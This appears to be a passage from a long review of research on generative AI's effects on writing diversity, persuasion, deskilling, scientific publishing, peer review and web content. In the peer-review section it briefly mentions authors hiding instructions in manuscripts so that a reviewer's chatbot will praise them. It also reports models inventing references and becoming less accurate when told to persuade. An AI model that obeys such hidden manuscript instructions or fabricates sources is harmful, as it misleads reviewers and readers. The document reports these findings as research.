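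The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale that goes up to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are larger than they sound, because the unaided writers' scores covered a range of only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

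An earlier experiment suggests that the way developers train a model affects how much it reduces variety in people's writing. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, collected 300 argumentative essays from 38 experienced writers. In each session a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between essays on the same topic was 0.154 without AI, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, and only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss came from InstructGPT's text. Both models are obsolete, but developers still train chatbots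 on human feedback.

*Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 review, pooled six such comparisons from four studies with 1,017 participants. It estimated the average loss of variety at 0.86 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions, but with so few studies the true figure could plausibly be from 0.40 to 1.33. Removing one outlying result lowers the average to 0.66.

### Whether different models give different answers

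In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) doubt that people could restore variety by using different chatbots, because different models give similar answers. They tested more than 70 models on 100 realistic open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity of one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

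Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures mean little without a fair comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. They found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* did so two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. But nobody gave the same requests to a comparable group of people, who might also repeat one another.

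The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The models' answers seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found many other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, so they are right that two clusters is a poor description. However, 80.5% of the 750 answers still mentioned a river, so there was little variety, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version they criticize, and Jiang and colleagues now call such changes at the time of use an important part of the solution.

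### Editing, rewards and mixed models

These tests concern what models write, but people can change or reject that text. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomized trials, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a camera. In each trial, half the participants could use a chatbot freely while they wrote. Half of those with the chatbot and half of those without it could earn a bonus for originality, while the rest could earn one for quality.

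The chatbot's first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". On average these drafts were 43% more alike than the texts people submitted, so editing restored much of the variety, but the submissions from people with AI were still significantly more alike than those from people without it on 19 of 28 tests.

Rewarding originality also increased variety somewhat. Among people with AI, those who could earn the originality bonus wrote pitches that were more varied on six of seven measures, mostly because they copied less of the chatbot's text. The smaller story trial showed the same pattern, but its result could have been due to chance. Even with the bonus, people with AI produced less varied work than people writing alone. Jo and Raghavan also found that people with more experience of AI copied more from it, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will go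 away as people get used to chatbots.

How people and AI divide the work also affects the variety of what they write. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected 2,200 short stories and 2,200 scientific hypotheses under 11 arrangements, from people working alone to people copying an AI answer. Copying gave the best ratings for the least effort but reduced variety the most. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of imagined personalities instead of one model also increased variety in most arrangements.

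Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by changing the AI's instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personalities, and suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same setup. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that a different prompt can make AI-assisted essays more varied in structure than unaided ones. So some common ways of using AI do cause homogenization, but it can be avoided. These experiments don't show whether companies will build in variety, or whether people will bother with it when copying is easier.

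### Persuasion and false beliefs

A writing assistant can also influence what people think about a subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it to argue either for or against social media.

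People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the side its suggestions favored. Convenience explained some of this, since people who hurried were more affected, but the assistant also influenced people who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which is small but not trivial for a few minutes of writing. Even among people whose views differed from the assistant's suggestions, only 30% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced.

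This comes close to harm without technical failure, because a model can favor some opinions without anyone intending it to. But Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. An ordinary chatbot's accidental slant is probably weaker. The survey also came soon after the writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

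In the largest experiments on persuasion, researchers explicitly instructed AI to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average version of the experiment, people's opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side, on a 100-point scale, than those of people who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

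In these tests, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, which is less than popular fears about AI persuasion would suggest. Training and instructions mattered more, and the most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. That instruction also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under it and 78% under the others. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

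The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence, while a comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated. Those who discussed the theory became about 20% less confident in it on average, and the change lasted at least two months. Chatbots can therefore improve or damage public knowledge by similar means, depending on who instructs them and what people choose to discuss. A believer who never raises the subject gets no correction, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

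### Lost skills and skills never learned

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety has overlooked deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability through lack of practice. They found little about it in the documents that leading developers publish about their models. They also found only ten papers on cognitive and mental health, and none on deskilling, among roughly 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. They suggest this is partly because a company can spot a violent or obscene answer as soon as a model produces it, whereas a lost skill becomes visible only after many harmless conversations. They also suspect that companies have little reason to encourage people to use their products less.

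Their count is fair evidence that AI engineers neglect the subject. It is weaker evidence that researchers in general do, because doctors and psychologists publish elsewhere and a keyword search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use other terms. The quality of the evidence of harm matters more, and it varies a great deal across the studies that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite.

The randomized trials mostly show that people can learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers an unfamiliar task, and those with AI averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without it. Those who let the AI do the work learned least. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues with nearly 1,000 management consultants, those with AI did better at data science tasks but worse on technical questions about the same skills. They were also more confident in the AI, and people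 who trust it more but know less are in a worse position to check its work.

Better tool design may prevent much of this loss. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, whose classes were randomly assigned to practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. This result supports Chalkidis and Søgaard's proposal that assistants should ask questions and make users think, which they illustrate with a few sample conversations but don't test.

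Evidence that people lose skills they already have is thinner. The most striking case is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that may become cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study is observational, as its title states, and the finding comes from comparing the periods before and after AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could therefore have caused some of the decline. Chalkidis and Søgaard mention that the clinics assigned examinations to AI or no AI at random, which makes the study sound like a randomized trial of deskilling, but the random assignment began only after the AI arrived.

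The surveys are weaker evidence still. Gerlich questioned more than 600 people, and Lee and colleagues more than 300 office workers and other professionals. In both surveys, people who relied more on AI did less critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity while people wrote essays, and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used a chatbot. Those people also had trouble remembering what they had written. This shows that they put in less effort at the time, but it doesn't show that they lost the ability to write.

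Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge most of these limits and call for longer studies. They also accept that handing a mental task to a machine needn't be harmful, since adults who already understand arithmetic lose little by using a calculator. Losing a skill does more damage if people need it when the AI is unavailable or to judge whether the AI is right, and the Polish doctors need theirs for both reasons.

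### From one person to a society

An experiment on individuals measures what happens when some people get AI and everything around them stays the same, but the claims about institutions and public knowledge are about what happens when nearly everyone has it and editors, employers and officials respond. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, attribute effects on society partly to many individual interactions that compound. The effects of these interactions may well compound, but they can also cancel out or disappear across a population.

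Variety shows why it isn't enough to multiply an individual effect by the number of users. Nguyen and colleagues define a population's variety as the average difference between two texts that anyone might pick at random. If a fraction *x* of people use AI, it equals

(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*,

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided texts, *A* between two texts written with AI, and *M* between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.60, *A* is 0.40 and *M* is 0.58. When half the population uses AI, variety falls only to 0.54, but when everyone does it falls to 0.40. The first half of users cost 0.06 and the second half 0.14, so a society could adopt AI for years and see little change before most of the loss arrived. If *M* were 0.70 instead, because AI writes about things people don't, half adoption would cost nothing at all. In some of their arrangements variety did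 peak at partial adoption.

The formula assumes that people don't influence one another, and that those who choose AI are like those who don't. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing texts from their experiment, rather than observing people choose whether to use AI. The result can be quite different when people and AI respond to each other's work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks that produced stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only networks started with the most variety and gradually lost some, while the mixed networks started with about as little as the human-only ones and ended with the most.

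How an institution gathers information also affects whether it notices a loss of variety. Suppose one person in 100 knows that a new heater fails in old buildings and would say so in a letter to the agency that regulates heaters. Now suppose that drafting with a chatbot halves the chance that such a person mentions it. If the agency gets 20 letters, the chance that at least one contains the warning falls from about 18% to 10%. If it gets 1,000, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 99%, although officials still have to find the letter. These figures assume that the chatbot leaves the warning out of only some letters. If it leaves the warning out of every letter, getting more letters doesn't help.

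Persuasion differs because people often hear from both sides. If a campaign got 5% of adults to talk to its chatbot, and each moved by the 9.4 points in the British experiments, average national opinion would move by about half a point, of which perhaps 0.2 points would remain a month later. A rival campaign with an equally good chatbot could cancel that out. A slant in a writing assistant used by half the country would be harder to cancel, even if its effect on each person were much smaller, because it would push most people the same way and few would notice. A small accidental slant in a popular product could therefore matter more for public opinion than a large effect from one campaign.

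How AI affects workers' skills depends heavily on their employers. A hospital that learns its doctors are missing growths might schedule regular practice without AI or have a second doctor check the images. It might also cut training because AI makes each examination look easier. An experiment on individual doctors can't show which response is more common. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend simulating institutions to find such problems before they happen. Simulations would be cheap and fast, but a simulated hospital responds only in the ways its designers thought of.

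A more convincing test would randomize whole institutions. A health service with 60 hospitals could choose 30 at random to introduce AI this year and 30 to wait, then compare how many growths doctors in each group find on days without AI. This would remove the main weakness of the Polish study and include the effects of whatever the hospitals did in response to AI. It would still miss changes that affect every hospital at once, such as medical schools teaching less of the skill because they expect AI to take it over.

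## Evidence from scientific publishing

Scientists leave unusually good records of their work. Most papers have a date, named authors, an abstract and a list of references, so researchers can compare science before and after chatbots in more detail than they can compare courts or public agencies. These comparisons are limited because nobody has randomly assigned AI to whole scientific fields, and a lot else changed in the same years, including the number of people doing research on AI.

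### The rise in submissions

Scientists often post preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed yet, on arXiv, a server where volunteer moderators screen them for basic quality. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's total submissions for three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The number doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. At the earlier rate of growth, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did.

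Boboris thinks AI tools contribute to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. That is very likely, but the totals don't show which papers AI helped to write. Gault (2026) reports that computer science submissions have grown sixfold in two years, while Avasthi (2026) applies that figure only to arXiv's artificial intelligence category. Because AI is a popular research subject, submissions to that category would grow even if no author used AI tools.

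On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time. Writing a paper used to take so long that moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than usual. AI has removed that limit, much as it removed the friction in public consultations. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

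Despite the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 1,789 more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This is weak evidence that the limit failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also required its authors to submit their papers to arXiv before November 2, and its public list had 1,665 papers. Many of these would have gone to arXiv anyway, but the deadline could account for a good part of the rise. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the co-author who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

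The total number of submissions may be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and use up much of the moderators' time. If 500 people who each sent six papers a month now send two, arXiv receives 2,000 fewer papers, about 5% of its September total. Growth in submissions from other people could easily hide that drop, though the moderators would notice the difference. More useful measures would be how long papers now wait and how many support tickets they generate (almost 9,000 for September's submissions).

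arXiv allows authors to use AI only if they disclose it and the research meets scholarly standards, so some of the unwanted papers involve misuse. An honest but minor paper breaks no rule, but it still lengthens the queue. Dietterich says that good papers can wait for days or weeks as a result. To the extent that acceptable papers cause this delay, it is a mild aggregate harm.

The remedies also have drawbacks. Avasthi complains that volunteers' free hours now determine how much science enters the record, and that even rejected papers count toward the limit. A fast and careful researcher with three good results in October has to hold one back. Since January 2026, newcomers have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. In May, arXiv said it would impose one-year bans on people who submit careless AI-written work, but Inside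 Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reported doubts that arXiv's staff could enforce this on such a scale.

Conference submissions have grown even faster. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. STOC's list has 1,665 papers, about twice the 800 or so submissions that STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports for each of the previous two years. The final number may be lower, because this copy of the list predates the deadline for authors to upload a video about their work, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. If every paper on the list got three reviews, the 99 members of STOC's program committee would have to write or arrange about 50 each, compared with 24 each for 800 papers.

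### More papers on fewer topics

Larger studies try to identify which authors use AI. Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints and used the wording of abstracts to infer which researchers had started writing with a language model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that these researchers' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language isn't English.

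Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers in more complex language used to receive better assessments, but among AI-assisted papers the more complex ones tended to be weaker. This is the best evidence so far that AI can ruin a signal of quality in a real institution, as the earlier calculation about polished letters predicted. Where researchers used AI within the rules, the loss of that signal is an aggregate harm.

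The estimates of output are less certain. Someone who is about to finish several projects may start using a chatbot because they have so much to write. An author with ten abstracts has more chances to trigger the detector than one with two, which could make productive people look like AI users. And people who heavily edit a chatbot's text may escape detection. These problems cast doubt on the exact percentages more than on the direction of the effect, since experiments on individual writing tasks also find that AI saves time.

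In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using titles and abstracts to identify those that relied on AI methods. Scientists who did such work published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.63% and their engagement with one another's work by 22%, as AI-assisted research moved toward areas with plenty of data. Each scientist had a good reason to work in those areas, so this too would be an aggregate harm.

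However, "AI" in that study includes decades of machine learning from before ChatGPT, such as programs that classify images. The study therefore shows how computational tools in general can affect a field's choice of topics, and chatbots may have a different effect. Scientists at wealthy laboratories are also more likely to adopt new methods and to publish a lot whatever methods they use. And concentrating on fewer topics can be sensible. If thousands of biologists turn to proteins because a new tool makes them much easier to study, research on some neglected insects may be delayed, but medicine may advance faster.

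Better data would require authors to say when they use AI, and few do. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model. Disclosure puts authors at a disadvantage, because readers who learn of such help rate the work 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. HKUST Library describes a similar gap in computer science, where up to 22% of papers showed signs of AI use but only 1% of a sample of 200 disclosed it. This uncertainty also affects hiring committees, which use past papers to predict a candidate's future work and can no longer easily tell how much of those papers was the candidate's own.

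### Invented references and formulaic papers

Scientific papers, like court filings, sometimes contain references that a chatbot invented and the author failed to notice. Auditors search databases for every item in a paper's reference list, then check the missing ones by hand. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large audits. Topaz and colleagues, writing in the *Lancet*, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues examined a similar number of papers from four collections and estimated that nearly 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025.

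The two audits agree about the direction but not the scale, probably because they covered different collections and required different standards of proof. Such choices can greatly affect the results. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) initially found fabricated references at a rate of 17% in surveys of AI research, but a check of the papers' source files lowered the rate to about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications had come from mistakes in how the software extracted the references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, only 30 of 464 suspicious references turned out to be invented.

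Peer review doesn't reliably catch invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a top AI conference. GPTZero's staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of the papers. Three to five reviewers had read each of those 53. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references across three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference.

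Models made these errors and careless authors passed them on, but the audits are still useful for judging institutions because they show that reviewers often assume a reference exists. That assumption was reasonable when inventing a convincing reference took some effort. The rise over time could partly be because databases are slow to add new publications, which makes recent references harder to find, but checking by hand should remove most of that bias.

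Formulaic papers are harder to classify. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *PLOS Biology*, searched for papers that used a large public survey of Americans' health to link one factor to one disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from January to early October 2024. They inferred AI's involvement mainly from the timing. The main alternative explanation is paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, though a mill that uses a chatbot is also a case of AI misuse.

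Honest researchers could also cause a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 students each use AI to test one possible link in the survey, and none of the links is real. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about 50 of them will get a positive result by chance. If journals publish only those 50 results, readers will see 50 false discoveries, although no student cheated and the software made no mistakes. Nobody has measured how much of the increase arose this way.

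### Chatbots as reviewers

Reviewers use chatbots too. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially altered 6.5% to 17% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They compared how often certain words appeared across thousands of reviews, which can estimate the share of AI text without identifying individual reviewers. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as a share of reviews rather than of text. The two shares differ because a review may contain only one altered paragraph. Chatbots have improved so much since 2024 that the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

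Using a chatbot to write a review is misuse if the conference forbids it, as some of these did. So is hiding instructions in a manuscript so that a reviewer's chatbot will praise it. About a tenth of the 448 social media posts that Chakravorti and colleagues collected discussed this practice. Using a chatbot is acceptable if the rules allow it and the reviewer checks its work, but it can still weaken the review process. A paper gets several reviewers so that one will notice what another misses. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study in which leading models from four companies tended to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. Three reviewers who rely on such models may offer little more than one opinion.

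It is harder to say whether reviews have got worse overall. Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed 14 people who help run AI and computing conferences, and all said that peer review was under strain long before generative AI. One said that committee members each had 8 to 15 papers to review for a single conference. The interviewees thought AI had worsened the problem by increasing submissions and tempting tired reviewers to cut corners. If reviews have got worse since 2022, there are therefore several possible causes, and comparing reviews from before and after wouldn't show how much each contributed.

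AI can also help reduce reviewers' workload. STOC offered authors optional automated feedback on their papers before the 2026 deadline. If authors correct an error at that stage, reviewers don't have to find it.

### Correct proofs and overloaded mathematicians

Many of the problems described so far would shrink if AI produced only good research. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are a test of that idea, since many AI-assisted results in these fields are correct and some are extraordinary. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. They find this extremely exciting for the growth of knowledge, but expect it to come "at a steep price" for the profession.

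On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On October 7, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of the model's sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The rest are useful to mathematicians, but someone has to work out which ones matter and connect them to earlier work.

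According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof. About 400 did not, and one mathematician checking one a week would take nearly eight years to get through them. This burden is only partly structural, because it doesn't come from thousands of separate users. OpenAI could have released the manuscripts gradually, or waited until all of them had code. But neither step would help for long if several other companies had similar models.

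Computer-checked proofs also weaken the general argument about AI and knowledge that checking will always take more work than writing. People need only confirm that the code states the right theorem, and a computer checks the rest, though understanding the proof takes longer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. DeepTech's Chinese-language article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of code. A computer had confirmed the logic before people understood the argument, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere started writing a guide for human readers.

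The proof is an enormous gain even if nobody reads all of it. But mathematicians also value proofs because the ideas in them help solve other problems. If AI produces correct proofs faster than people can understand them, mathematicians may know that many more theorems are true without knowing why. Whether this counts as damage depends on whether people need to understand mathematics or can leave that to machines.

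### A survey of early-career mathematicians

The strain on credit and training is clearest among people at the start of their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its manuscripts. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports the main results:

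| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months | About 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% feel less | 10% feel more |

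These figures come from people who chose to answer. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and spread from there, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in or pass it on. It also recorded intentions rather than departures, in a field where permanent jobs were already scarce. Better evidence of a loss would come from records of how many students leave over the next few years, compared with earlier years and with fields where AI has had less success.

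The written answers help explain the mood. In one, recounted by DeepTech, a research group shared an unsolved problem with a visitor after everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by AI. This is closer to misuse than to acceptable use because the visitor broke an agreement. The effect on other people's behavior extends beyond such cases. Some respondents said they no longer discuss unfinished work at conferences or end their papers with suggestions for future research, in case someone using a chatbot finishes the work before them.

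That secrecy is an aggregate harm to the production of knowledge. Mathematicians have always solved problems that others published, and doing so is acceptable. When a solution took months, the person who posed the problem could be open about it because they had a good chance of solving it first. Now that a solution may take an afternoon, it makes sense for each researcher to keep quiet, and everyone loses access to one another's half-formed ideas.

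Training may suffer in a similar way. Some students surveyed said that when they asked their supervisor a question, they were told to ask the AI. Others said that professors had sent them AI-written proofs to check. Castellacci and colleagues describe doctoral training as an apprenticeship in which people learn to write by writing and to program by fixing their own mistakes. They cite two experiments in which students who had a chatbot explain things understood more, while those who had it produce solutions covered more material but understood less. A supervisor could therefore use AI without harming a student's education, but doing so takes the supervisor's time, and a student under pressure to publish has a strong incentive to take the chatbot's solution and move on.

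Senior mathematicians have suggested that younger ones could specialize in simplifying AI's proofs and explaining them to others. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the field if that were the only work left. Some doubted that anyone would pay for this work and expected AI to take it over too.

### New ways to judge papers and people

STOC's organizers worry about authors who submit a correct and important result that they can't explain. Their 2027 rules therefore test understanding as well as correctness. An author must record a 20- to 30-minute talk about the paper's ideas. No one may be an author on more than five submissions, and every submission is public and lists its authors. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

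The talk is meant to replace the information that a well-written paper used to provide. It is harder to fake because an author must appear on screen and can't use an AI-generated presenter, though the author could still read out a chatbot's script. Talks for 1,665 papers would total about 700 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but STOC lets a reviewer reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Authors who are shy or speak little English could be at a disadvantage, and they are among the people AI has helped most with writing. Without anonymity, reviewers may also favor famous authors. The organizers call the rules experiments and plan to revise them for later conferences.

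The case for accepting such harms is stronger in mathematics than in fields where AI has mostly increased the number of papers, because a solved problem stays solved and researchers everywhere can build on it. Castellacci and colleagues find that measures of novelty and breakthroughs across science have not risen along with the number of papers, though these measures take years to register a change and may still rise. For now, twice as many submissions could mean twice as many discoveries, the same discoveries split across more papers, more people working in a fashionable field, or some mixture of these.

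Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematics departments to rely less on publications when hiring and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and evidence of mentoring. A department can do this well for five finalists, but if 300 people apply, it first has to choose those five, usually from lists of papers and letters of recommendation. AI can now help write both the papers and the letters.

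## Evidence from news, reference sites, courts and public agencies

Newspapers, courts and public agencies leave patchier records than scientists do. Publishers rarely release their visitor numbers, and a court file usually doesn't show whether someone used a chatbot to help write it. Researchers have made up for this partly by sampling the web and partly by using differences in when companies launched AI products. If Google summarizes search results in one country months before another, researchers can use the second country to estimate what would have happened in the first without the summaries.

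### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

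These figures depend on software that guesses from the wording whether a model produced a text. Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 10% of a sample, the true share is about 15%, because it misses far more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often detectors wrongly flag human writing by using pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone had a language model, and how much AI writing they miss by using texts of known origin.

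Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reports a much lower figure, 10%, from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew counted the English-language pages that scored above a fixed threshold on one detector, and didn't adjust for AI text that the detector missed. It found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, though only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also estimate about 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes many pages from before chatbots.

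Most of the growth in AI text is on sites that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. Over the whole period, the top group held about 4% of the pages, but someone following links at random would have spent 30% of their time there. A count of pages therefore overstates how much AI text people read. Government and university sites had the least AI text, at around 6%.

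Visokay and colleagues cite an audit in which Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly at small local outlets. Readers of those papers may have no other source of local news.

None of this shows that the web has got worse. Dolezal and colleagues looked for several kinds of decline and found only some of them. AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and their tone was far more cheerful. But months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed believed they were seeing more.

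The similarity scores were low for both groups (0.070 and 0.053), and AI-written sites may resemble one another partly because so many of them sell something. The comparison over time covers only 33 months, too few to rule out a small fall in accuracy. Even with these limits, the results support the worry about lost variety more than the worry about falsehood.

### Readers who stop at the summary

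In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of these overviews in a randomized experiment with 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. Others saw Google as usual, and a third group went to Google's conversational AI Mode.

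On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 average when the extension hid it. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so websites lost roughly 10 clicks for every 100 searches. Participants didn't search more often to make up for it. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen report a fall of 39.8% and find that the remaining visits were no more engaged.

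Observational data also link overviews to fewer clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. Some of the gap may exist because Google shows overviews for questions that need only a short answer. The experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same kinds of search with and without the overview.

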